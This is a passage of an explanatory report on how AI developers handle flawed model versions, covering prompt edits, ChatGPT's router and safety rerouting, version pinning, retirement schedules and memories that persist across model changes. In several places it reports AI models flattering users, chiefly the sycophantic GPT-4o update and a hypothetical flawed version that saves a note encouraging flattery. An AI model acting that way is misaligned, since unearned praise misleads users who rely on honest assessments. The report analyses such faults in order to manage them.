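The length limits, a prompt edit meant to curb Opus 4.7's wordiness, did harm despite weeks of testing. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on every model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might make a model less intelligent must also go through a trial period and a gradual rollout. Emergency edits can't wait for all of these steps, so they get the least testing.

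On balance, the objection is a good reason not to rely on a prompt edit alone. The GPT-4o edit was a stopgap before the rollback, so it mattered little whether it fixed the subtler forms of sycophancy. The GPT-5.5 edit had to stay in place for as long as the model was in use. That was tolerable because the fault was a verbal tic, and occasional mentions of goblins do little harm. If the fault had been bad medical advice, a prompt edit would have been a much weaker fix, especially since customers who write their own prompts would not have received it.

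### How far to trust the companies' accounts

Only the developers could have found out most of this. Outsiders can extract a system prompt or count how often a model mentions goblins, but they can't see which reward signal favored those mentions, search the fine-tuning data or learn that a testing team had misgivings. The companies also published embarrassing facts. OpenAI admitted that it had overruled its expert testers, and Anthropic admitted that weeks of testing had missed a harmful line. The companies had little reason to invent such facts, so these admissions are probably the most reliable parts of the reports.

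The companies' early explanations deserve more caution. McLaughlin's account of the system message lasted only a few days. In the Claude Code case, a user analyzed session logs and concluded that the model's thinking had become about 67% shallower by late February. In early April, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News, as bcherny, that part of this was probably an illusion, because a display change had removed the reasoning from the stored logs. Cherny also named two real changes: a February switch that let the model decide how long to think, and the medium default in March.

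Cherny did not mention the deletion bug, which was still active or only just fixed. He may not have known about it, since Anthropic took a long time to find it. The official report of April 23 starts with the March 4 change, so it does not explain the February decline reported in the log analysis. Either that analysis was wrong or the decline had another cause, and the published material does not show which.

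Motives are even harder to check. In the week before the report, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) described widespread speculation that Anthropic had weakened Claude to save computing power for other projects. Anthropic acknowledged the change in reasoning effort but denied that a shortage of computing power was the reason. Lower effort uses less computing power whatever the reason for choosing it, so users could not have determined the motive from their own logs.

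A company's first public explanation is sometimes true but incomplete. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March "to simplify options and improve response quality", according to its release note, which the site devicebase reproduced. Users did not read about the goblins until the end of April. In its first post on sycophancy, OpenAI described the restored GPT-4o as having "more balanced behavior" but did not mention that Altman's complaint had covered that version too. That became public only through reporters with sources inside the company.

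The companies also choose which incidents to write up. OpenAI described the o4-mini rollback of June 2025 in a single sentence of its release notes, and other incidents may have gone unreported. Three detailed reports are therefore a poor guide to how often each kind of fault occurs or how often a remedy fails.

The lack of before-and-after rates is the most serious obstacle to comparing remedies. Anthropic's 3% measures the harm from a prompt line, and OpenAI's goblin figures mostly show where the habit came from. There are no public figures for the flawed version of GPT-4o, the same weights with the new prompt, or the version that replaced them. OpenAI could have measured all three by running one fixed set of questions at each stage, and could have repeated the test on accounts with memories from those five days.

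## Service records of rerouting traffic to another model

The fullest public record of rerouting is OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), a dated log of changes to ChatGPT, including changes to which model answers which users. The entries give the rules for rerouting and are good evidence of how a company can redirect traffic and later reverse that decision. They include almost no measurements, so they offer little evidence of how many bad answers rerouting prevents.

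### How a router assigns a message

When a message reaches ChatGPT, software checks the user's plan and whether the user has picked a model. If not, a classifier assesses the message and the conversation so far. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) lists the variants available to the original GPT-5 router as a main model, a thinking model, a "mini" version of each, and a thinking-pro version. A quick factual question would normally go to the main model, a difficult proof to the thinking model, and a message from someone who had used up their allowance to a mini version. The software sends the text to the chosen variant and repeats the process for the next message.

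The developer reroutes traffic by changing this rule. The change can apply to everyone, as on June 12, 2026, when OpenAI withdrew the GPT-5.2 models and moved their existing conversations to GPT-5.5. It can apply to one group of customers, as in March 2026, when OpenAI let Enterprise customers make the smaller GPT-5.4 mini their default for automatic routing. It can also apply only to one kind of message, such as those with signs of emotional distress.

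Rerouting only one kind of message depends on a classifier to identify those messages accurately. Suppose a hypothetical service receives 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 10,000 are sensitive, and its classifier catches 90% of the sensitive messages but wrongly flags 2% of the others. The flawed model still answers 1,000 sensitive messages. The router diverts 9,000 sensitive messages and 19,800 ordinary ones, so more than two-thirds of the diverted messages didn't need rerouting. A stricter classifier would divert fewer ordinary messages but miss more sensitive ones. OpenAI's release notes give no rate for either error.

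Rerouting leaves the original model intact, so the developer can send messages back to it by changing the routing rule again. OpenAI did this within days of launching GPT-5.

### GPT-5's launch and the return of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5 as a single system that switched between models automatically, replacing a long menu of models that Altman called a "very confusing mess". Paying users could still select GPT-5 Thinking manually, but GPT-4o was no longer on the menu.

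Many users were angry. Goldman reports that some had lost models they treated as therapists, friends or romantic partners, while others disliked having no control over which model they got. Developers complained of worse performance. OpenAI said it had fixed buggy routing, and it raised usage limits.

Complaints about routing were hard to separate from complaints about the models because GPT-5 was the name of the whole system. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) points out that OpenAI's presentation made it unclear what "model" meant. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, suspected but could not confirm that the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models and combined their answers, which would explain subtle contradictions. Contradictions could also arise more simply if two consecutive messages went to different models.

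By August 12, users could choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking, and GPT-4o was back in the menu for all paying users by default. It stayed in ChatGPT until February 13, 2026.

The main advantage of rerouting is that a developer can bring the old model back within days if its replacement disappoints. This is also a risk, because the old model may have known flaws. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o's April 2025 update for flattery, and even the restored version drew complaints. After OpenAI replaced the model, some users wanted it back because of its warmth. A developer that reroutes people away from a flawed but popular model will face pressure to reverse a change that is technically easy to undo.

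### Sensitive conversations

OpenAI next tried rerouting single messages. Its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025) announced that the company would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models as part of a 120-day program. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI previews new safety features for ChatGPT* (2025) describes the plan as an upgrade to the GPT-5 router that would let it detect acute distress and send the prompt to a reasoning model.

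By late September 2025, OpenAI was testing this kind of rerouting, and GPT-4o users had noticed. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He said that when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, the system could switch mid-chat to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for those topics. It judged each message separately, and the switch was temporary. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

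A user who had chosen GPT-4o could get its answer to one message and another model's answer to the next. Only the messages where a bad answer could do the most harm are rerouted, so people keep the model they like for everything else. But the original model still answers when a conversation is going wrong without obvious signs of distress. For example, someone who is cheerful about a ruinous business plan might never trigger the switch.

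On October 3, OpenAI began sending sensitive messages from people using Auto or a non-reasoning model to GPT-5 Instant, its faster model. It had trained GPT-5 Instant to recognize and respond to distress, with guidance from mental health experts, and reported that the model now handled these conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking. Rerouting to slower models was in effect a temporary measure until OpenAI had retrained the fast one.

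### The router's removal for free users

On December 11, 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on the Free plan and Go, a low-cost subscription, to reasoning models. GPT-5.2 Instant became their default, and they had to select the Thinking model from a menu to use it.

The router had made a large difference to who got a reasoning model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites figures that Altman gave shortly after the August launch:

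| Plan | Share of users reaching reasoning models before GPT-5 | Share shortly after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Under 1% | 7% |
| Plus | 7% | 24% |

These figures may include people who picked a reasoning model by hand, so they don't isolate the router's effect. Still, few free users had sought out reasoning models before the router, and its removal meant they had to select one themselves again. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* suggests that OpenAI was counting on many of them not doing so. Neither article gives the share after the removal.

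OpenAI gave choice as its reason and told WIRED that Free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. The Decoder, drawing on WIRED's reporting, cites a source familiar with the matter who said the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. It also gives the higher cost of running those models as a reason. These explanations are compatible, since people who dislike waiting would give bad feedback and also come back less often.

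The Decoder and Gizmodo both reported that the removal also stopped distressed users from being forwarded to models better suited to them. OpenAI replied that GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety tests. A caption in an earlier copy of The Decoder's article makes the weaker claim that the model's scores were similar to or higher than those of reasoning models on most safety benchmarks, including tests of mental health and emotional reliance.

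This defense is reasonable but limited. Both articles say rerouted messages had gone to a reasoning or specialized model, but since October those from anyone on Auto had gone to GPT-5 Instant. If GPT-5.2 Instant handled distress at least as well, a free user lost little by talking to it from the start. However, the evidence comes from OpenAI's own testing, and a claim about "most" benchmarks allows for exceptions. Free users also lost a second check, since a separate classifier can catch signs of distress that the answering model would miss. Without that check, a model that misses the signs will also respond wrongly.

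### Routing in ChatGPT in 2026

Over the following year, OpenAI removed most of the automatic switching for paying individuals too. In March 2026, Auto became a setting called "Auto-switch to Thinking". Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reports that in August GPT-5.6 Sol took over both quick and longer answers for Plus and Pro subscribers, who had previously switched between separate models. On September 14, OpenAI ended automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for those plans.

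The one exception was that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes", according to the September note. An October version of OpenAI's help page on models repeats this. The November version omits the whole paragraph about automatic switching, but that doesn't settle whether the practice has stopped. Other automatic switches remain. OpenAI still offers Business customers a setting that lets ChatGPT use extra thinking while Instant is selected, and subscribers on the $200 Pro plan who use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance continue on GPT-5.6 Thinking.

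ChatGPT now uses one model per plan, and in the chat tab GPT-6 Sol powers every level from Instant to Extra High. Raising the level might reduce a fault, but it doesn't change the weights. To avoid a flaw in those weights, OpenAI would have to reroute messages to a different model, such as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### When the router was at fault

Starting on August 5, 2025, a bug at Anthropic sent some ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, and the answers got worse. Those servers were set up for a coming feature that would let the model take in 1 million tokens (short pieces of text) at once.

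*A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted at first. On August 29, Anthropic changed its load balancing, the way it spreads requests across servers. The change was not meant to affect quality, but it raised the misrouted share to a peak of 16% on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong servers.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a session had landed on the wrong servers, its later requests tended to go there too (Kellogg, 2025, *Anthropic full postmortem*). In a hypothetical set of 1,000 sessions with 20 requests each, misrouting 0.8% of requests would affect 160 of them. If each request were routed independently, about 148 sessions would include a misrouted request, and nearly all of those would have just one or two. If whole sessions stuck to the wrong servers, all 160 would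 fall in 8 sessions. Those 8 people would find the model consistently bad while the other 992 saw nothing wrong, and asking again in the same session would probably not help.

That pattern makes a fault hard to recognize from complaints. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), early reports looked like normal variation in user feedback, and the company started investigating in late August, when the reports became more frequent and persistent. By then, two other bugs were also degrading answers. InfoQ quotes Anthropic's explanation that the three bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms.

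Anthropic fixed the routing without changing the model. It deployed the first fixes for the three bugs between September 2 and 4 and completed the remaining rollouts between September 12 and 18, more than six weeks after the misrouting began. A developer that relies on rerouting as a remedy needs to monitor where requests go, because a rule that looks correct can still fail for a small group of users.

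### What a switch leaves in the conversation

Even when the router works, the new model has to continue from the old model's replies, which might include ten turns of praise for a bad plan.

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured how much such a history matters. They took nine models from several developers and tried every pairing. One model, A, wrote all the assistant's turns except the last, and another, B, wrote the last. For each conversation e, they compared the score s with the score B got when it had written the whole conversation itself:

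δ_(A→B)(e) = s_(A→B)(e) − s_(B→B)(e)

A negative average means that A's replies made B do worse than it would have done with its own.

They used 200 conversations from each of two tests. In CoQA, the model answers ten questions in a row about a passage, and the score measures how far the words of the last answer overlap with the correct one. In Multi-IF, the user adds instructions over three turns, for example about format or required words, and the model passes only if it satisfies all of them at the end. The table gives some of the largest effects, with a few from within OpenAI's own range:

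| Model for earlier turns | Model for last turn | Test | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 nano | Multi-IF | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 nano | Multi-IF | +10.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 mini | Multi-IF | +5.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Multi-IF | −6.1 |
| GPT-5 nano | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Multi-IF | −7.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 nano | CoQA | +4.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | DeepSeek V3.2 | CoQA | −4.5 |

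Of the 72 pairings of different models, 16 showed a statistically significant effect on CoQA and 18 on Multi-IF. Chance alone would produce about four on each.

The CoQA result is more informative about rerouting. The passage with the right answers stayed in the conversation, so the last model could have checked it, but sometimes it stayed consistent with the earlier answers instead. The Multi-IF effects are larger but harder to interpret, because the final score also depends on how well the first model followed the early instructions. Part of Claude Sonnet's 13-point boost to GPT-5 nano's score comes from how well Sonnet itself followed those instructions.

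Switching between GPT-5 variants made almost no difference on CoQA, but it made a clear difference on Multi-IF for the smaller variants. The CoQA result is encouraging because a developer will usually reroute to another of its own models.

Khraishi and colleagues also found that a simple sum predicts most of the average effects:

Δ_(A→B) = μ + α_A + β_B + ε

Here μ is the overall average, α_A is how much model A's text tends to help or harm the model that follows, β_B is how model B tends to respond to other models' text, and ε is the remainder. The sum explains 70% of the variation on CoQA and 74% on Multi-IF. Across the two tests, the α values had a correlation of about 0.6 and the β values only about 0.2, so a replacement that handles inherited text well on one task may handle it badly on another.

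The experiment makes it likely that after a switch in mid-conversation, the old model's replies still influence the new model. It stopped after the new model's first reply, so it doesn't show whether that influence fades as the new model adds turns. None of the nine models was a flawed version in this report's sense, and neither test measured flattery.

In temporary safety routing, the substitute model's text also influences the original model. After a careful model answers one sensitive message, the original model resumes with that answer in its history. GPT-5 nano's gains suggest that a weaker model can benefit from a stronger model's text, but in that case the stronger model had written every earlier turn. One careful reply among twenty flattering ones might help much less.

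A developer could measure this before switching. Khraishi and colleagues recommend recording which model wrote each turn and replaying old conversations through the intended replacement. If the old version was sycophantic, the developer would replay conversations from that period and check whether the replacement withdraws the unearned praise or builds on it. Khraishi and colleagues also suggest adding a short instruction at the handover, but they did not test one. Users can remove the inherited replies by starting a new chat, though any saved memories will carry over.

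## Outside audits of version pinning

Prompt edits, rollbacks and reroutes are all up to the developer. An API customer can pin a version alone, simply by putting a different name in the request. With OpenAI's Python library, the two kinds of request look like this:

```python
from openai import OpenAI

client = OpenAI()
question = "Should I quit my job to sell ice sculptures by mail?"

# Alias: OpenAI decides which snapshot answers
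client.responses.create(model="gpt-5-mini", input=question)

# Snapshot: the August 7, 2025 version answers until OpenAI retires it
client.responses.create(model="gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07", input=question)
```

When OpenAI points the alias at a newer snapshot, requests that use the alias go to a different model, even though the customer's code hasn't changed. A developer who sees a sudden change in behavior therefore won't find its cause in the code's history.

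### Four customers in a bad update

Suppose a provider sells a snapshot called model-may that behaves well. On June 1 it releases model-june and points its alias there, but model-june turns out to flatter people. On June 5 the provider points the alias back to model-may, and on July 1 it moves the alias to a repaired version, model-july.

A travel site uses the alias. A bank pinned model-may in the spring. A tutoring company launched on June 2 and pinned the newest snapshot it could get that day. A novelist uses only the provider's chat app, which follows the alias.

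| Customer | May | June 1 to 4 | June 5 to 30 | From July 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel site (alias) | model-may | model-june | model-may | model-july |
| Bank (pinned before the update) | model-may | model-may | model-may | model-may |
| Tutoring company (pinned to the flawed snapshot) | Not yet open | model-june | model-june | model-june |
| Novelist (chat app only) | model-may | model-june | model-may | model-july |

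The travel site had four bad days, which ended without it having to do anything. The bank avoided the flawed version but will miss the improvements in model-july until someone there changes the model name.

The tutoring company followed the usual advice to pin and had the worst outcome. The provider fixed the problem by moving the alias, which the company doesn't use, so the company stays on model-june until an employee reads about the problem, picks another snapshot and tests it. Suppose each company has 10,000 conversations a day, with the flattery rates from the earlier invented example (5% normally, 20% under the flawed version). The travel site's customers get 6,000 extra flattering replies in total. The tutoring company's students get that many by the end of June 5, and another 1,500 every day after that.

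The novelist had the same four bad days as the travel site but had no model name to change to switch versions. Any notes the app saved during those days are still there. It would have been difficult even to find out which version was answering. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven providers they examined, all of which run both an API and a chatbot, discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot uses.

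Real incidents don't always produce all four situations. The only documented way for API customers to get the flawed GPT-4o update was through an alias, so perhaps nobody had pinned it. According to Anthropic, the Claude Code faults never reached the API.

### What outsiders can check

The bank is relying on a promise that model-may will stay the same. In their August 2026 audit, Abraham and Bucknall examined how much of that promise an outsider can verify. They covered nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also covered seven hosts, which run models from several developers on their own servers: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

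One rater answered 29 questions about each provider, on subjects such as version names, changelogs, retirement and safety evaluations, with four extra questions for hosts. The rater used only public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source and a quotation for every score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the providers separately, so nobody knows how often two raters would have agreed.

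| What the provider offers | Providers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Documentation of a snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
| A public list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way for outsiders to confirm that the model being served is the one evaluated | 0 |

At four of the nine providers, the rater found no documentation of a snapshot that customers could pin, even though a date in a model's name suggests that the model is fixed. The missing alias lists would matter if a provider announced that model-june was flawed, because the travel site would want to know whether its alias had pointed to that model, and on which days.

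The last row shows zero because nothing public ties the model name in an API reply to a particular set of weights, system prompt and classifiers. Replies usually include a name, but the provider fills it in. Providers' safety reports don't always match the API either. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report does not specify which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic came closest to identifying the tested model. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, although some of the figures on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions.

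The audit measured disclosure, so none of this is evidence that providers secretly swap models. A provider could keep every promise and still score zero. The zeros are probably the most reliable numbers in the table, because the researchers searched for counterexamples to each one. The five and the two depend more on one person's reading of the documentation.

An outsider could send the same questions to a snapshot every week and look for changes in the answers, but the terms of service may restrict this. Six of the nine providers either explicitly restrict benchmarking or forbid competing uses in language that could cover it.

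#### One name, many models

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases under that name in nineteen months. DeepSeek kept the name so that existing software would continue to work, and it published notes on the releases. But a customer whose logs contain only "deepseek-chat" would have to match a reply's date against those notes to work out which version produced it.

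Models with the same name can also differ between hosts. Azure OpenAI applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not. Hosts can also store a model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, which can affect its answers. Of the seven, only Together AI disclosed the precision it used for each model.

Replicate has the strongest guarantee in the sample. It identifies each deployment by a content hash, a string of characters computed from the deployment's contents. Changing even one weight would change the hash. Old versions remain available under their hashes, so someone who tested a model in May can call exactly the same one in October.

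Abraham and Bucknall take this as proof that providers could pin versions firmly if they wanted to. A customer still has to trust Replicate to compute the hash honestly, since checking it would require a copy of the files. Customers of closed models will never have that copy. But a developer could publish a hash with each safety evaluation and return the same hash with every reply, so that any later mismatch would break a specific promise.

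### How often developers leave out the pin

In *LLM Code Smells*, Montreal software researchers Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) scanned 692 open-source projects with a tool that checks for nine poor habits in code that calls language models. The most common was failing to pin the model version, which the tool flagged in 381 projects (55%) and which accounted for 15,100 of its 28,617 alerts.

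The tool is fairly accurate at detecting unpinned calls. In a sample of hand-labeled files, it raised 97 alerts, of which 84 were correct, and missed 14 real cases. The false alarms and misses nearly cancel out, so the overall count is probably about right. But the tool reads one file at a time, so it can misclassify a call when another file or a server setting supplies the model's name. Any such tool could also misclassify calls that use Anthropic's undated snapshot names, such as claude-sonnet-4-6.

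An earlier study by the same group, *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025), found a lower rate, with unpinned calls in 72 of 200 projects (36%). The newly collected projects in that study needed more than 20 stars (a measure of popularity on the code-sharing site GitHub), while the later study accepted projects with three. The researchers also extended the tool between the two studies. The higher rate in the later study therefore doesn't show that developers have become more careless.

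Neither study shows how many of these projects were harmed. An alias is a sensible choice for a hobby project whose owner may not look at it again for a year, because a snapshot would eventually stop working. Both studies covered only public code, and a bank may pin versions more consistently in its private code.

Pinning is usually easy to add where it matters, since only about 3% of the files in the larger study had an unpinned call. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues suggest sending every request through one piece of code that accepts only snapshots, and adding an automatic check that rejects aliases before new code goes live.

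### Testing a version before adopting it

A pin gives a customer time to test a new version before switching. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a procedure for this. The customer first writes down what the model must do, in a form a program can check. The customer then groups test prompts by what could go wrong, runs each prompt several times on the new version, and scores each group separately. If any group scores below its threshold, the customer delays the switch until a person has reviewed the results.

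One example is an assistant that writes server-side code. Its database code might have to pass more than 95% of tests, its structured output might have to follow the format every time, and it might be allowed no security violations. Separate scores matter because an overall average can hide a failure. A new version that writes better database code but sometimes breaks the format could have a higher average and still crash the customer's software.

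Chishti and colleagues tested this on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times. Results for database and login tasks were stable across models, while results for tasks that required structured output varied more. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript when the prompt specified Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data.

They also report that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they think points to an unannounced change in Anthropic's infrastructure. Ordinary randomness is at least as good an explanation. The trial used Claude's web interface, which offers no fixed versions and no control over sampling, and a few runs aren't enough to distinguish a changed model from random variation.

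The arithmetic shows how little a few runs can establish. If a version breaks the format with probability p on each run, the chance that it gets through n runs without a failure is

(1 − p)^n

A version that fails one time in ten will pass a five-run test 59% of the time. The customer needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of catching it, or 299 runs if the version fails one time in a hundred. Running each prompt 299 times is affordable for a handful of critical prompts but expensive for thousands.

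#### An early dispute over drift

Disagreements about how to measure such changes go back to 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. As Chishti and colleagues recount, the share of its code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the June version had started to put formatting marks around its code. The marks stopped the code from running unedited, but the study had not checked whether the code inside them was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor also pointed out that the study's math test, which asked whether numbers were prime, had used only prime numbers. A model that switched from usually guessing "yes" to usually guessing "no" would appear to have become much worse, although it was no worse at telling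 primes from other numbers.

The objections are right about ability, but the 10% figure still describes a real problem for some customers. A program that fed GPT-4's replies straight into a code interpreter would have broken in June, however good the code was, though a person copying code from a chat window would hardly have noticed. OpenAI offered the March and June versions as separate dated snapshots, so a customer pinned to the March version could have fixed the program before switching.

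#### Costs can change too

Token use is worth testing as well as answer quality. Microsoft (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its successor, Sonnet 5, on 15 programming and system-design scenarios, running each model five times per scenario, for 150 runs in total. On one scenario, one run used 6.6 million tokens and another used only 16,000 with the same prompt. Expensive runs were occasional with Sonnet 4.6 but the norm with Sonnet 5. A customer who tested only answer quality would not have noticed this until they were billed.

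Serious Insights' *LLM Model Update Risk Management* recommends a "shadow mode" for workflows where a mistake would have serious consequences. The new version processes real requests alongside the old one, but nobody acts on its answers until the customer has compared the two. This temporarily doubles the cost but catches problems that invented test prompts would miss.

### When pinned versions retire

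All pins eventually expire. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises customers at least 60 days' notice before the company retires a publicly released model, and recent notices have been close to that minimum. Anthropic gave 61 days for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it retired on November 30, 2026, and is giving exactly 60 for Opus 4.5.

OpenAI has recently given about six months' notice before shutting down some models. According to Private DevOps, a site for software engineers, OpenAI announced on June 11, 2026 that it would shut down six snapshots on December 11, including the August 2025 versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows a similar period for some image models. Other models may be getting less notice. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained in the title of an October 30 thread that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down "without required notice" on January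 14, 2027, which was 76 days away.

Companies that resell access to AI models can set their own dates for withdrawing them. On July 31, GitHub (2026) listed several models that it would remove from its coding assistant, Copilot, on September 1.

| Version | Notice | Shutdown | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's API | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's API | November 23, 2026 | January 22, 2027 | 60 |
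| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, August 2025 snapshots | June 11, 2026 | December 11, 2026 | 183 |
| gpt-image-1.5 | June 2, 2026 | December 1, 2026 | 182 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, GitHub Copilot | July 31, 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 32 |

Copilot users therefore lost Opus 4.5 143 days before its scheduled retirement from Anthropic's own API. A host can also offer a model for longer than its developer does. Abraham and Bucknall found that AWS Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku until September 10, 2026, also 143 days after Anthropic retired it on April 20. If a developer retired a model because of a fault, customers could keep using it for months through a host with a later retirement date. Customers who want to keep an old version a little longer might welcome that delay.

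After the shutdown date, a request for the retired snapshot returns an error. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of its automation service that any workflow still calling Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that day. Pinning therefore removes the risk of an unannounced change, but the pinned snapshot will eventually stop working, which is at least easy to notice and plan for.

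Switching to an alias does not always avoid the problem. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether the gpt-5-mini alias would keep working after the snapshot's shutdown, and which model it would then point to. In another thread, *Deprecation notice*, a user complained that a shutdown list included the alias gpt-4-turbo but not the snapshot behind it. OpenAI's image-model shutdowns of December 1 included an alias, chatgpt-image-latest. Anthropic was clearer about Opus 4.5, stating that the undated name would retire with the dated one.

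The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. In June, OpenAI told users of gpt-image-1-mini to move to gpt-image-2. In a later version of its list, OpenAI recommends two variants of gpt-image-2.6 instead. Customers who followed good practice and moved early would have tested a model that OpenAI then stopped recommending as the replacement.

People who use only the chat app have the least choice of model version. When GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default in May 2026, paying users could keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*. The GPT-5.1 models stayed available in the API after they left ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A subscriber who preferred them could in principle have kept using them there, but without ChatGPT's interface or saved memories.

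### Stability against safety fixes

The tutoring company's case is the main argument against unconditional pins. Suppose the provider announces on June 5 that it will retire model-june in 60 days, and the company waits until the last day to switch. By then its students will have received 94,500 extra flattering replies, compared with 6,000 for the travel site's customers. With six months' notice, the students would receive around 280,000.

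The provider could silently replace the weights behind model-june with better ones, but that would break the promise that makes a pin useful. The bank could reasonably object, even though its own snapshot was sound, because it could no longer assume that its tests applied. Most updates aren't emergencies, and a customer shouldn't have to repeat weeks of checks whenever the provider thinks it has improved the model. Microsoft's token counts show that even a newer model from the same family can behave in unexpected and unwelcome ways.

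Providers can deliver some safety fixes without changing the pinned weights. Anthropic, for example, could use the classifiers around a pinned model to block a newly discovered type of dangerous request for all customers on the same day. This works when the harmful content is easy to recognize. Flattery is much harder to block, since a classifier would have to judge, for instance, whether praise for a business plan was deserved.

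The provider could easily email every customer on model-june, describe the fault and name a sound snapshot to use instead. OpenAI and Anthropic already notify affected customers about retirements, so they have the means. Abraham and Bucknall propose making more disclosure compulsory. Under their scheme, a large change in a model's abilities or refusals would require a new safety evaluation, and a measurable drift in its answers would require updated documentation. Providers would also have to disclose changes to prompts, classifiers and routing within a fixed time. The thresholds are only illustrations so far, and a provider could tune its models to stay within them on the official test prompts while the models' answers to other prompts drifted.

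Warnings are enough when the customer who ignores them suffers most of the harm. But the tutoring company's pin mostly harms its students, who probably don't know it exists. When the fault is flattery, it seems reasonable to leave the decision to the company and keep urging it to switch versions. If model-june gave dangerous medical advice, the provider would have a strong case for withdrawing it within days, even though some customers' software would stop working. Customers could plan for that if their contracts allowed a shorter notice period for serious safety faults.

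## Product documentation on user data that outlives a model change

A business using a pinned snapshot notices when the provider retires it, because its requests start to fail. In a chat app, the user can still reopen an old conversation with their notes and settings in place, but a different model answers. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI wrote in its release notes that ChatGPT would switch old chats to "the closest GPT-5 equivalent" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

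### What ChatGPT keeps and who wrote it

| Material | Where ChatGPT keeps it | Who writes it | What happens when the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | Separately from chats | A model, sometimes at the user's request | Not stated, but they stay until someone deletes them |
| Memory drawn from past chats | In a store that ChatGPT keeps updating | A model | Not stated |
| Custom instructions | Account settings | The user | They apply to all chats, old and new |
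| Personality | Account settings | OpenAI writes the presets and the user picks one | It applies to all chats, old and new |
| Project files and sources | The project | The user or a model | The project moves to a newer model |
| Custom GPTs (assistants with their own instructions) | With the GPT | Whoever built it | They move to the closest newer model |
| Old conversations | Chat history | Both | They continue on a newer model |

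The next model almost certainly gets the memories in the first two rows. OpenAI doesn't say so outright, but it describes memory as a feature of the account and doesn't mention separate notes for each model.

Models write more of this material than users may realize. Since February 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to save a reply to a project as a source, which OpenAI promotes as a way to turn good answers into "reusable knowledge". A user could save a glowing market analysis from a flattering model version alongside their own sales figures, and a later model would treat both as reference material.

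According to OpenAI, a saved memory that conflicts with the personality a user has selected may override or reduce it. The company's example is a preference for serious, professional responses, but a memory that encourages flattery could have the same effect. A flawed model version might save the note "User responds well to enthusiastic encouragement". If the user later picks the Candid personality, which is supposed to point out risks and gaps, the old note may soften its responses.

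Users can write custom instructions of up to 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. Changes take effect immediately, even in existing conversations. In a forum thread, *Does the "Customize ChatGPT" feature actually influence responses across all models?*, a user complained of finding very little official documentation on how closely each model follows the instructions. An instruction that someone adjusted to suit one model version may be too strong or too weak for the next.

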